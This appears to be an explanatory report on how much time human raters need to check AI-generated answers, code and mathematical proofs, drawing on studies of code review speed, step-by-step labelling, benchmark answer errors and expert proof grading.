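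The rule also makes sense for the ratings of tone and presentation that Google mentioned in its reply to Alba, and for judging whether an answer followed instructions. If a user asked for five bullet points in plain English, the rater can check this by reading the answer, which takes about two minutes for 500 words. An hour of fact-checking would raise the cost of that rating without improving it. A developer could sensibly have many people judge style and pay a smaller group of specialists to judge accuracy.

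Some of the raters' tasks also came with evidence. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes one in which workers received a question, an answer, and a few sentences from the answer with their sources. At the pace of Irons and colleagues' participants with a full article, a rater could check about four such sentences in three minutes, not counting the time to read the rest of the answer. The work still required care, since answers often misrepresented the evidence or added information that wasn't in it, as Google warned in its document.

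The rule is harder to defend where a small error can hurt someone, as in Google's own example of a dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A rater may well find the standard dose on a reliable page with a quick search, but one without medical training is much less likely to find out whether that dose suits a patient with kidney disease. A rater who has never heard of the drug can't rely on "current knowledge" either.

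Helpfulness is hard to separate from accuracy, since a clear, friendly answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine isn't helpful. Raters who don't check facts may be judging accuracy by tone without realising it. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research by Hosking and colleagues in which an answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people thought it contained. A developer that wants ratings of style alone can avoid part of this problem by asking about style separately. If raters give one overall preference after a quick search, the developer can't tell whether they chose the more accurate answer or the more confident one.

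## How long does it take to check code?

In one experiment, developers took about eight minutes to compare two short pieces of code. At the speed usually recommended to code reviewers, a 200-line change takes about 40 minutes to read, so comparing two such changes takes about 80 minutes. Raters can also run the code, which sometimes settles the choice in a minute or two. But many faults appear only with unusual inputs, and others don't affect the output.

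### What a quick run can miss

To check a program fully, a rater has to understand the request, get the program running, try ordinary and unusual inputs, and read the code for security holes and anything that will make it hard to change later. Programmers who work with AI have to do the same checks. One participant in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, said the tools had increased the time spent asking whether code is correct, maintainable and secure.

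A small, self-contained function is quick to understand and run, but larger programs can be slow to set up. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* that some need particular hardware or exact software versions, which are hard to work out from the code, and that an incomplete program may not run at all.

Running a program on one ordinary input can expose a serious fault. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted such a fault in a program that converts numbers between formats, making it use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Converting 255 to hexadecimal would give 377 instead of FF.

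Other faults appear only with inputs that a rater may not think to try. One task in *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The project's developer had tested this function with 26 cases of ten kinds, including empty text, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. A rater who tried only "hello" could easily approve a version that fails on emoji. Running all 26 cases at half a minute each would take 13 minutes.

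Security holes are even harder to find, because the program usually works correctly for honest users. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) uses a real example from a library that unpacks ZIP archives. A malicious archive could place a file outside the chosen folder if a neighbouring folder's name began with the chosen folder's name, as "reports-private" begins with "reports". Ordinary archives would unpack correctly, so a rater would have to spot the problem in the code or build a malicious archive to test it.

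Some faults also depend on timing. In a race condition, for instance, a program fails only when two of its parts run in the wrong order. "In three minutes, you're never going to find that," a developer said in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025).

Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from 32 reviews and found that 75% made the code harder to understand or modify but didn't affect the software's visible functions. A rater who only has to say which program works can ignore most of these, but one who grades code quality has to look for them.

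### Three hundred lines an hour

The usual advice on how fast to read code comes from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers reviewed every change to the company's conferencing system, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code in total, according to a CMCrossroads article by the people who ran the study. The developers used review software from SmartBear, which had an interest in showing that reviews work.

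The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that developers reviewed code best at about 300 lines an hour or less, which is about 12 seconds or more per line, and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. An anonymous summary on Cacher, a site for code snippets, gives matching figures. It adds that speeds under 500 lines an hour are still good, but that faster reviewers miss a significant percentage of defects.

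Dr. Dobb's also told readers to expect about 15 defects per hour. The number found in a given amount of code then depends on reading speed:

defects found per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour and finds 15 defects in that time finds 50 per 1,000 lines. If another reviewer reads twice as fast and still finds 15 an hour, the rate drops to 25 per 1,000 lines. In a 200-line change, the slower reviewer would find ten defects and the faster one five.

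The evidence behind the 300-line figure is weaker than its popularity suggests. Conley notes in a blog post on the study that the researchers drew their defect figures from only 300 of the 2,500 reviews. They counted any code change made because of the review as a defect, which could include renaming a variable. Some reviewers took far longer than others over the same code. The researchers counted only the defects that reviewers found, so we can't tell how many they missed, and some reviews may have been slow because the code had many defects. I would treat 300 lines an hour as a sensible pace for careful reading, not as a threshold above which reviews stop working.

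### Comparing two 200-line changes

The reading time for a change is:

minutes = 60 × lines ÷ lines read per hour

Checking a 200-line change takes 40 minutes at 300 lines an hour, and comparing two such changes takes 80. At 500 lines an hour, the times are 24 and 48 minutes.

A rater may check the second change faster, because they already know the request and the surrounding code, but it still adds work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers who saw AI-written fixes alongside a colleague's code felt responsible for checking both, and reviews took longer when more fixes were shown. The tool's developers solved the problem by hiding the fixes unless reviewers asked to see them, but a rater comparing two programs has to check both.

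Eighty minutes is also longer than the hour after which Cisco's reviewers became less effective. A tired rater could find fewer faults in the second program and so prefer it. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 people in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. A vendor could balance this out by varying the order of the programs from rater to rater.

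Project Ohm's specialists included coders, and its 110-minute cap would leave 30 minutes after both 40-minute readings to run the programs, write 15 to 31 sentences and make any revisions. Other raters described limits of five to 15 minutes, but these were mostly for chatbot answers and fact-checking and may not apply to code. The table shows how much code a rater could read within those limits if a vendor did apply them and the rater spent no time running the code.

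| Time for the comparison | Lines in each program, at 300 an hour | Lines in each program, at 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 25 | 42 |
| 15 minutes | 38 | 63 |
| 110 minutes | 275 | 458 |

### How long people took in experiments

Liu and colleagues came closest to timing a coding rater's job. They asked 18 developers to choose between two short pieces of code written for the same request, mostly by AI models. Each choice took 7.8 minutes on average, and 99% took less than about 26 minutes. Judging which piece was correct took 6.8 minutes, and judging which was faster or more secure took about nine. Three developers judged every pair, so each pair took 23.4 minutes of paid time on average.

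Iannone and colleagues used longer code. Their participants, mostly master's students, compared two AI-written fixes for each of four security holes in Java programs. The two fixes in each pair had 43 to 130 changed lines combined. Participants had 75 minutes for all four pairs and took 68 on average, or about 17 minutes per pair. They spent part of that time rating each fix on six questions and explaining their choices. They couldn't run the code, but the researchers told them both fixes passed the relevant tests.

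The eight fixes changed 339 lines in total, so participants checked about 300 changed lines an hour. This matches Cisco's figure partly by chance, because participants also had to read the original code and answer questions. Their average time was also close to the cap, which suggests that some would have taken longer if they could.

Even with 17 minutes per pair, some people evidently didn't read much of the code. The researchers asked eight simple questions, such as what a newly added function was called, and 26 of the 119 people who had agreed to the use of their data got most of them wrong. The results exclude these 26 people. A vendor that looked only at their choices could not easily have spotted them, because both fixes in each pair worked, so neither choice was clearly wrong.

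Of the explanations given for the choices, 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Ease of understanding is a reasonable tiebreaker between two working fixes, but a rater in a hurry may choose the program that is easier to follow without checking whether it works.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed Python files of about 77 lines each. Participants had up to ten minutes per file, so anyone who read a whole file had to read at least 460 lines an hour. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer. In the clearest case, the label added about 15 seconds to the time they spent looking at a 25-line passage.

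Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length as before, which suggests they did not scan it in more detail. Spending more time on a log may therefore not mean checking it more closely.

Tufano and colleagues measured how many faults people missed, which neither of these two studies did, though they used mostly human-written code. They planted 48 faults and weaknesses in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and had professional developers review the programs, with the software already set up and tests available. Reviews without AI help took 42 minutes on average, including about 12 minutes writing comments. The median review caught half of the planted problems. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so the reviewers worked at very roughly 360 lines an hour, not much faster than the recommended pace.

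Other developers in the experiment started from a review written by ChatGPT. They took 56 minutes on average and also caught a median of 50% of the planted problems. They mostly looked at the parts of the code that the AI review commented on, and that review had missed more than half of the problems. AI reviewers have improved since then. Those in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) accepted about 1% of buggy programs, but rejected 14% to 16% of correct ones.

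| Source | What people checked | Average time | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two short pieces of code | 7.8 minutes | Not measured, but a majority of three chose the correct code in most pairs |
| Iannone and colleagues | Two security fixes with 43 to 130 changed lines in total | 17 minutes, questions included | Not measured |
| Khojah and colleagues | One file of about 77 lines | Up to 10 minutes allowed | Not measured |
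| Tufano and colleagues | One program of 75 to 528 lines | 42 minutes without AI help | Half, in the median review |

These times exclude most of the work of getting a program to run. Tufano and colleagues prepared a server for their participants, and the two 2026 studies involved only reading.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests can do part of a rater's work, but code that passes them may still be unfit to use. In a 2025 study, METR gave an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to be added to its project's main code.

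All four changes that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests hadn't caught.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the 15 changes, and 26 minutes on average to repair one that had passed the tests. The quickest repair to a change that passed would take 15 minutes. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so fixing code that passed would take about a third as long as writing it. METR calls its repair estimates very rough, and the original developers didn't make them. A rater would have to notice the same problems to grade the code fairly, but wouldn't have to fix them.

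In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from five models. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews their peers rated highly, and didn't tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI code by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

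The 68% is a reason to be cautious about human judgments of code in general. The reviewers were well-paid experts on their own projects with no reported time limit, and they still rejected nearly a third of the changes that the projects had accepted. Some of these rejections may reflect higher standards today, or the lack of the automatic checks that maintainers normally use. METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would get. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current models probably do better.

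METR asked the maintainers how long each review took, but it reported neither review times nor repair times for this study. The human-written changes in the follow-up averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the first study. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing 17 lines takes 3.4 minutes and reviewing 500 takes 100 minutes, which is longer than the 78 minutes the original developers spent on the whole task. The 300-line rule can overestimate review time for large changes because they often contain a lot of documentation, tests and repetitive code, which a reviewer can check much faster.

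### When a run and a glance are enough

A rater doesn't have to approve code for release. If one of two short functions crashes on the first example in the request and the other works, a rater can choose between them in a minute or two, and reading the code for 40 minutes would almost never change that choice.

Raters can also miss many faults and still choose correctly. Suppose one program has a serious fault and the other has none. The rater finds the fault with probability p and otherwise guesses, so:

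chance of choosing the better program = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

A rater can compare two programs by picking the one in which they find fewer faults and guessing if there is a tie. If one program has a single fault and the other has none, a rater who finds half of all faults, like the median reviewer in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, would choose correctly 75% of the time. One who reads faster and finds only a quarter would still be right 62.5% of the time. If the programs have two and four faults instead, the chances are about 77% and 66%. These figures assume that all faults matter equally and that the rater never mistakes correct code for a fault. Real raters would do somewhat worse, but a developer could make up for some of the errors by collecting several quick opinions.

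Of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 73.3% said they check AI-written code by running it and looking at the output, while 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. An engineer in Khojah and colleagues' study said he would "take a glance to see if it is doing something absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on tests.

Experienced developers on projects with high standards say they check AI code more carefully. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's trial of AI coding tools, 75% said they read every line. Screen recordings of 44 tasks showed them spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which would be about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

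Quick checks let bugs through. In the *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* survey, 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI code in which a subtle bug later appeared. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, since a programmer may accept thousands of pieces of code in a year. A programmer who discovers the bug can fix it, but a rater usually never sees the program again, so the mistaken preference stays in the training data.

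As models improve, raters can also settle fewer comparisons by running the code, because both programs are more likely to handle the obvious inputs. The remaining differences take longer to find.

Liu and colleagues' results support using short checks to judge whether a short function works. The majority vote of three developers scored 84.9% on correctness, with half credit for undecided pairs, and clearly picked the wrong code in only about 6% of pairs. However, the checks took 6.8 minutes per developer, which is longer than a quick look.

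On security, the same developers scored only 59.7%. They judged 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, although an automatic security checker had flagged a weakness in one program of each pair. When they picked one program as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time. None of them reported low confidence in their security judgments. They had spent longer on these pairs than on the correctness ones, so a higher time limit probably wouldn't have helped much unless they also knew what a security hole looks like.

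## How long does it take to check mathematics and multi-step reasoning?

Matching a final answer to a known one takes seconds. Following a written solution step by step takes minutes or hours, and judging a new research proof can take days or weeks. A rater with 15 minutes can match answers and follow short solutions, but can't properly check a long one.

### Matching a final answer

Software can do most of this checking. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests AI models on recent mathematics competitions, uses a program to extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with the official one. People are also quick, with the students in *Flaw or Artifact?* taking about six seconds to judge each answer.

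A right answer can still come from faulty reasoning, though. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people with olympiad experience read AI solutions that ended in the right answer. When a solution also needed a valid proof to count, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%. Checking only the final answer was therefore a much less reliable test of o3's reasoning than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also can't help a rater choose between two solutions with the same answer.

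Matching fails, too, if the official answer is wrong. The people who check official answers often have little time themselves.

### Five minutes to review an exam question

Time helps much less when the reviewer doesn't know the field. GPQA, from 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that its writers designed to resist web searches. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% without the questions they later identified as flawed.

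Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If someone can work out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

For the outsiders, k is 12%, so in half an hour of searching they found the answer to about one question in eight. For the experts, k is 53%. Both groups had to answer the questions from scratch, while a rater who sees a worked answer has more information. But someone who can't find the answer in half an hour will probably also struggle to spot a plausible mistake in an AI's answer.

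*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists. Each question came with a rationale, a written argument for its answer. A review took three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using both human review and AI analysis. It concluded from published research that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

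One example question was how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard to mean that the hour applies to vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. A reviewer with five minutes could easily have found the one-hour figure and stopped there.

The organisers responded with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for these questions and 15.4% for the public set. They say the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They also call this level of disagreement normal for difficult expert material. This is a reasonable defence against the 29% figure, since experts can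 disagree about a question without its answer being wrong, but experts still disputed about one in six public questions.

Neither review shows that the five-minute rule caused the errors, because neither compared short checks with long ones. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for writers, who had to submit questions that leading AI models got wrong. A model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers. If the models fail all 50 and also fail 190 of the 950 with correct answers, 240 questions go forward and 21% of them have wrong answers, up from 5% of the drafts. Under these assumptions, reviewers would need to be much more careful than the original error rate suggests. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, systematic review of the exam by a team at Alibaba.

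Similarly, a writer on Mercor's "stumper" projects whose reference answer is wrong may think they have beaten the model when the model was right.

### Labelling one step at a time

When there is no known answer, or the reasoning itself matters, someone has to follow the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a large OpenAI project in which people read AI solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and labelled each step. A correct, reasonable and easily verified step was positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it didn't. Any other step was negative.

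The labellers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The researchers didn't give them a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

In the first phase, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. For the remaining 95% of the data, they stopped at the first wrong step.

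A sample record that OpenAI published with the data shows how much work this can save. The problem was to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 20. The AI solution had 16 steps, but the third gave the wrong prime factors for 200,000, so the labeller stopped there. The record gives a total time of 278 seconds for seven labels, or about 40 seconds each. Some of the labels were for alternative versions of the third step. At the same pace, the other 13 steps would have taken almost nine more minutes.

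One record is too few to establish a typical time, but it makes 30 seconds per step a plausible rough estimate. The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or about 11 per solution. At 30 seconds per label, the labeling would have taken about 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work for one person.

The step labels seem to have been worth the effort. OpenAI trained one reward model on them and another on whether final answers were right, then used each model to pick the best of 100 AI solutions to each question from recent exams. The model trained on step labels picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, so the step labels may not explain the whole difference.

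Some researchers have since automated the labelling. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses a logic-checking program to label steps. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with AI systems that search for documents before they answer, a language model labelled the steps and the researchers checked 50 examples by hand. They agreed with the model on 84% of the step labels. Another AI model's labels matched closely on the steps that gave an answer, but hardly more than chance on the reasoning steps. The labels for reasoning steps depended on whether the reasoning added anything useful, which is harder to judge than whether a calculation is right.

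### A 30-step solution

Suppose a solution has 30 steps and a rater needs 30 seconds for each. Checking the whole solution takes 15 minutes. A rater with only five minutes can check ten steps. If one step is faulty and the rater picks ten at random, the chance of reaching it is:

chance = steps checked ÷ total steps = 10 ÷ 30 = 1/3

A rater who reaches the faulty step also has to recognise the fault. "The sequence is bounded, so it converges" sounds right, but the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on is bounded and never settles on a value. If the rater recognises 80% of the faulty steps they reach, the chance of finding the fault falls to 27%.

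Spot checks work less well for reasoning than for facts. A rater can look up a date without reading the rest of the answer, but step 17 of a proof usually depends on earlier steps, so checking ten random steps may well take longer than five minutes. Missing an error can also do more damage in reasoning, because one faulty step can invalidate everything after it, while an answer with one false claim among 20 may still be mostly useful.

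Most raters would probably read from the beginning instead and stop when they found a mistake, as OpenAI's labellers did. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of the 30 steps, they reach it after 15.5 steps on average, or just under eight minutes. But they have to read a correct solution to the end, which takes the full 15 minutes. The average time for a batch therefore depends on the share of faulty solutions, f:

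average minutes = 7.75f + 15(1 − f)

OpenAI mostly showed its labellers solutions with wrong final answers. In the second phase, about 87% of solutions ended in a wrong answer, and at that rate checking one would take 8.7 minutes on average. If only 10% of solutions were faulty, the average would be 14.3 minutes. So raters need more time per solution as models improve, even if the solutions don't get any longer or harder.

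Checking both solutions in a comparison takes 30 minutes. A rater with less time could split it between the two, or spend it all on one and reject that one only if they find a fault. The table shows the rater's chance of choosing the better solution, assuming they know that exactly one has a faulty step and recognise that step when they reach it.

| Time for the comparison | Steps checked | Chance with the time split evenly | Chance with all the time on one solution |
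|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 58% | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 67% | 83% |
| 15 minutes | 30 | 75% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 100% | 100% |

If a rater knows that exactly one of two solutions is faulty, concentrating on one works better because a complete check of either shows which is faulty. Real raters rarely know this. If the two final answers differ, at least one must be wrong, but both might be. If the answers agree, both solutions may be sound, and the rater could spend the full 30 minutes and find that they differ only in style.

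Some researchers have deliberately given people less time than this. In *HoT* (2025), participants had at most two minutes to judge whether an AI answer was right, using only the reasoning on the screen and no scratch paper. At 30 seconds a step, they could check four steps. If they couldn't verify an answer in time, the researchers counted it as judged incorrect, assuming the participant had little confidence in it. Commercial raters who run out of time usually have to choose an answer or lose the task, so the data may not record their doubts.

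### Grading competition proofs

Competition proofs are a good test of how fast experts can work because the problems are self-contained and usually have official solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges grade 5,062 AI proofs in four weeks, most of them for problems at high-school level. Every judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

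The researchers decided that judges "cannot reasonably spend hours studying each problem". Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, which makes roughly 5,570 gradings. Even if every judge worked 40 hours a week, the average could not have exceeded:

13 × 4 × 40 × 60 ÷ 5,570 ≈ 22 minutes

The judges did different amounts of grading and probably had other work. If they worked half-time on average, each grading took about 11 minutes. Either figure is far below the hour or more that GDPval's experts spent on a comparison.

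The judges had a lot of help, including official solutions where available and, after the first few hundred proofs, AI summaries that flagged possible gaps. They said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. They could also decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, which production raters often can't do without losing pay.

When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. The researchers estimated each judge's error rate, p, by assuming that the judges made mistakes independently:

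0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. However, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the judges' mistakes were mostly on incorrect proofs. About 57% of the proofs were incorrect. If all the disagreements came from missed errors, each judge passed about 9% of the incorrect proofs. The true figure could be higher, because two judges who miss the same error count as agreeing.

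More thorough grading takes much longer in total. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours on university-level AI proofs, or more than 20 hours each on average. They graded only problems from areas in which they had published, marked exactly where each error occurred and justified every score. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. *Hard2Verify* (2025) took over 500 hours of labelling AI solutions step by step, including three rounds of review. It also found that models tend to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a rater who only skims the opening will often miss the error.

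Marking schemes also save time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions on a screen that showed the points for each part of the proof and a reference solution next to the AI's. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) also gave its five experts a marking scheme for each problem. A scheme shows graders where the difficult parts are, so they don't have to solve the problem first. It helps much less if the AI takes a different approach, which a fair grader has to accept if the proof works.

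The times in this table are for different kinds of material, and only the first is a strict limit.

| Source | What people checked | Help they had | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | An AI answer with its reasoning | None | At most 2 minutes |
| Phan and colleagues | An exam question and its answer | A written rationale | 3 to 5 minutes |
| OpenAI's sample record | Steps of a mathematics solution | The final answer | About 40 seconds per label |
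| Dekoninck and colleagues | A competition proof | Official solutions, later AI summaries | At most about 22 minutes on average, in 40-hour weeks |

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic proof grader because expert grading takes so much time and money, but its main results still rely on human experts.

### Checking research results

A new research proof has no official solution to compare it with, and no one may know whether the result is true. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), AI systems wrote proofs of up to eight pages to try to solve problems from research mathematicians. About 30 experts refereed the proofs, with two or three per submission, and graded each as essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or rejected. The previous batch had relied on informal online discussion. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*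 (2026) recalls that one of OpenAI's attempts in that batch seemed likely to be correct at first, but OpenAI had to reassess it after specialists and others criticised it.

For most research results, only dates are available, and these can mislead. OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026, that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes a companion paper in which nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, count only five mathematicians and note that their version appeared on the day of the announcement.

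The check took more than one day, however. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had privately asked the mathematicians to verify the proof, so they must have had it before the announcement. They also worked from an edited version of the model's output, which was presumably easier to follow than the original.

Checking can also continue for weeks after publication. OpenAI published ten more results in August 2026, each with a machine-checked proof. Four weeks later, according to Kallel and El Louadi, mathematicians still hadn't settled whether the formal version of one result matched its intended meaning.

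A proof can contain mistakes even when its conclusion is right. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking system that runs on leading AI models, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A reviewer who checked only whether each result was true would therefore have been right to approve all eleven preprints, even though every one had a proof that needed correcting.

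A proof can also pass several reviews and still be wrong. In another case from the same notes, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify found a major error. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it.

Mathematicians who work with AI have to decide how much of the work to check themselves. For *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), the author checked the statement of the theorem, the overall structure of the proof, its main reductions and the chain of results it depends on. The proof also went through two outside AI-assisted audits. Because these audits don't replace a full human one, the author published the paper as a preliminary report and invited readers to report errors.

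### When checking is faster than solving

Checking is much faster than solving when a person can test the answer directly. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 by trying primes in order has to do 23 divisions before reaching 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

A short proof can also be much quicker to check than to find. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years without success, until a language model found an approach that led to a correct proof less than a page long. An expert may need an hour or more to be sure that a dense page is correct, but that is a tiny fraction of the time people had spent looking for the proof.

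*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement. A single example can't establish such a statement, so the checker has to follow the argument instead of just testing an answer.

Even a counterexample can take a lot of checking. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports using AI to find a counterexample for a nearly 15-year-old open question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. About half the project's time went on constructing and refining the result, and much of that was spent turning the first candidate into a statement that a computer could certify. Using AI mostly shifted the human work from finding arguments to verifying them, though the whole project still took far less work than a proof from scratch.

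A proof may assert a lemma, a smaller result used along the way, without an argument because it seems obvious. If it isn't obvious to the rater, they have to prove it themselves, which can completely remove the time advantage of checking over solving. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) told its annotators to accept a claim only if the proof justified it sufficiently, and to treat plausible but unsupported assertions with caution. Such a rule saves time because the annotator can mark the gap without filling it. But two raters may disagree about what needs a justification, especially if one of them knows the field better.

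Long case analyses are also slow to check because there are so many cases, even if each one is routine. If a proof splits a problem into 40 cases and each takes three minutes, the checker needs two hours. They also have to confirm that the 40 cases cover every possibility, and nothing on the page shows that a case is missing. The four-colour theorem is an extreme example. Its 1976 proof relied on a computer to go through the cases, and a complete machine-checked version followed only in 2005, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

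A proof may also rely on other papers. The checker has to find each cited theorem, confirm that the proof quotes it accurately, and check that its conditions hold in the new setting. If the proof cites five papers, a rater with 15 minutes who spends three on each has no time left for the proof itself. Reviewers often accept well-known results without rechecking them, which is sensible, but *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* argues that readers need to know which results a reviewer accepted this way and which arguments they reconstructed.

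Checking whether a result is new requires still more reading. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a machine-checked proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem's wording was vague, so people first had to work out whether the proof answered the question Erdős had meant. A volunteer then searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none. In the second batch of First Proof, three AI systems solved a problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem. A referee who didn't know the earlier paper could have verified every line and still mistaken the proof for original work.

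## Do short limits make judgments worse, and what can make up for them?

Short limits do little harm when a rater can take in everything at a glance, as with most photos. They probably do much more harm when the rater has to read a long passage or test a program. However, recent studies of such work mostly set one limit for everyone instead of comparing several. Extra raters, AI tools, automatic tests and formal proofs can replace a lot of rater time, but each leaves something for a person to check.

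### Tasks a rater can take in at a glance

Some time limits improve judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search, with various time limits or none, and compared their answers with editors' judgments. The workers did better with a limit, and best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Rahbariasl's *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* found no significant difference in quality between limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Neither study asked people to check whether a document was correct, which takes longer than judging its relevance because a few sentences are often enough to show what a page is about.

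Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, showed 30 people photos of dogs and asked them to pick the breed from a list of ten. Each photo disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. With two very similar terriers counted as one breed, people were right 88.3% of the time after 0.1 seconds, 97.8% after one second and 96.0% after 2.5 seconds.

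In the published version, Lim and colleagues (2026) conclude that performance "diminishes only slightly" as viewing time falls. That is fair for the cut from 2.5 seconds to one, where accuracy rose slightly, but the error rate at 0.1 seconds was more than five times the rate at one second. Accuracy fell most for photos in which the dog looked small, from 95.0% at one second to 68.8% at 0.1 seconds. A limit that is long enough for most items can therefore be much too short for the difficult ones.

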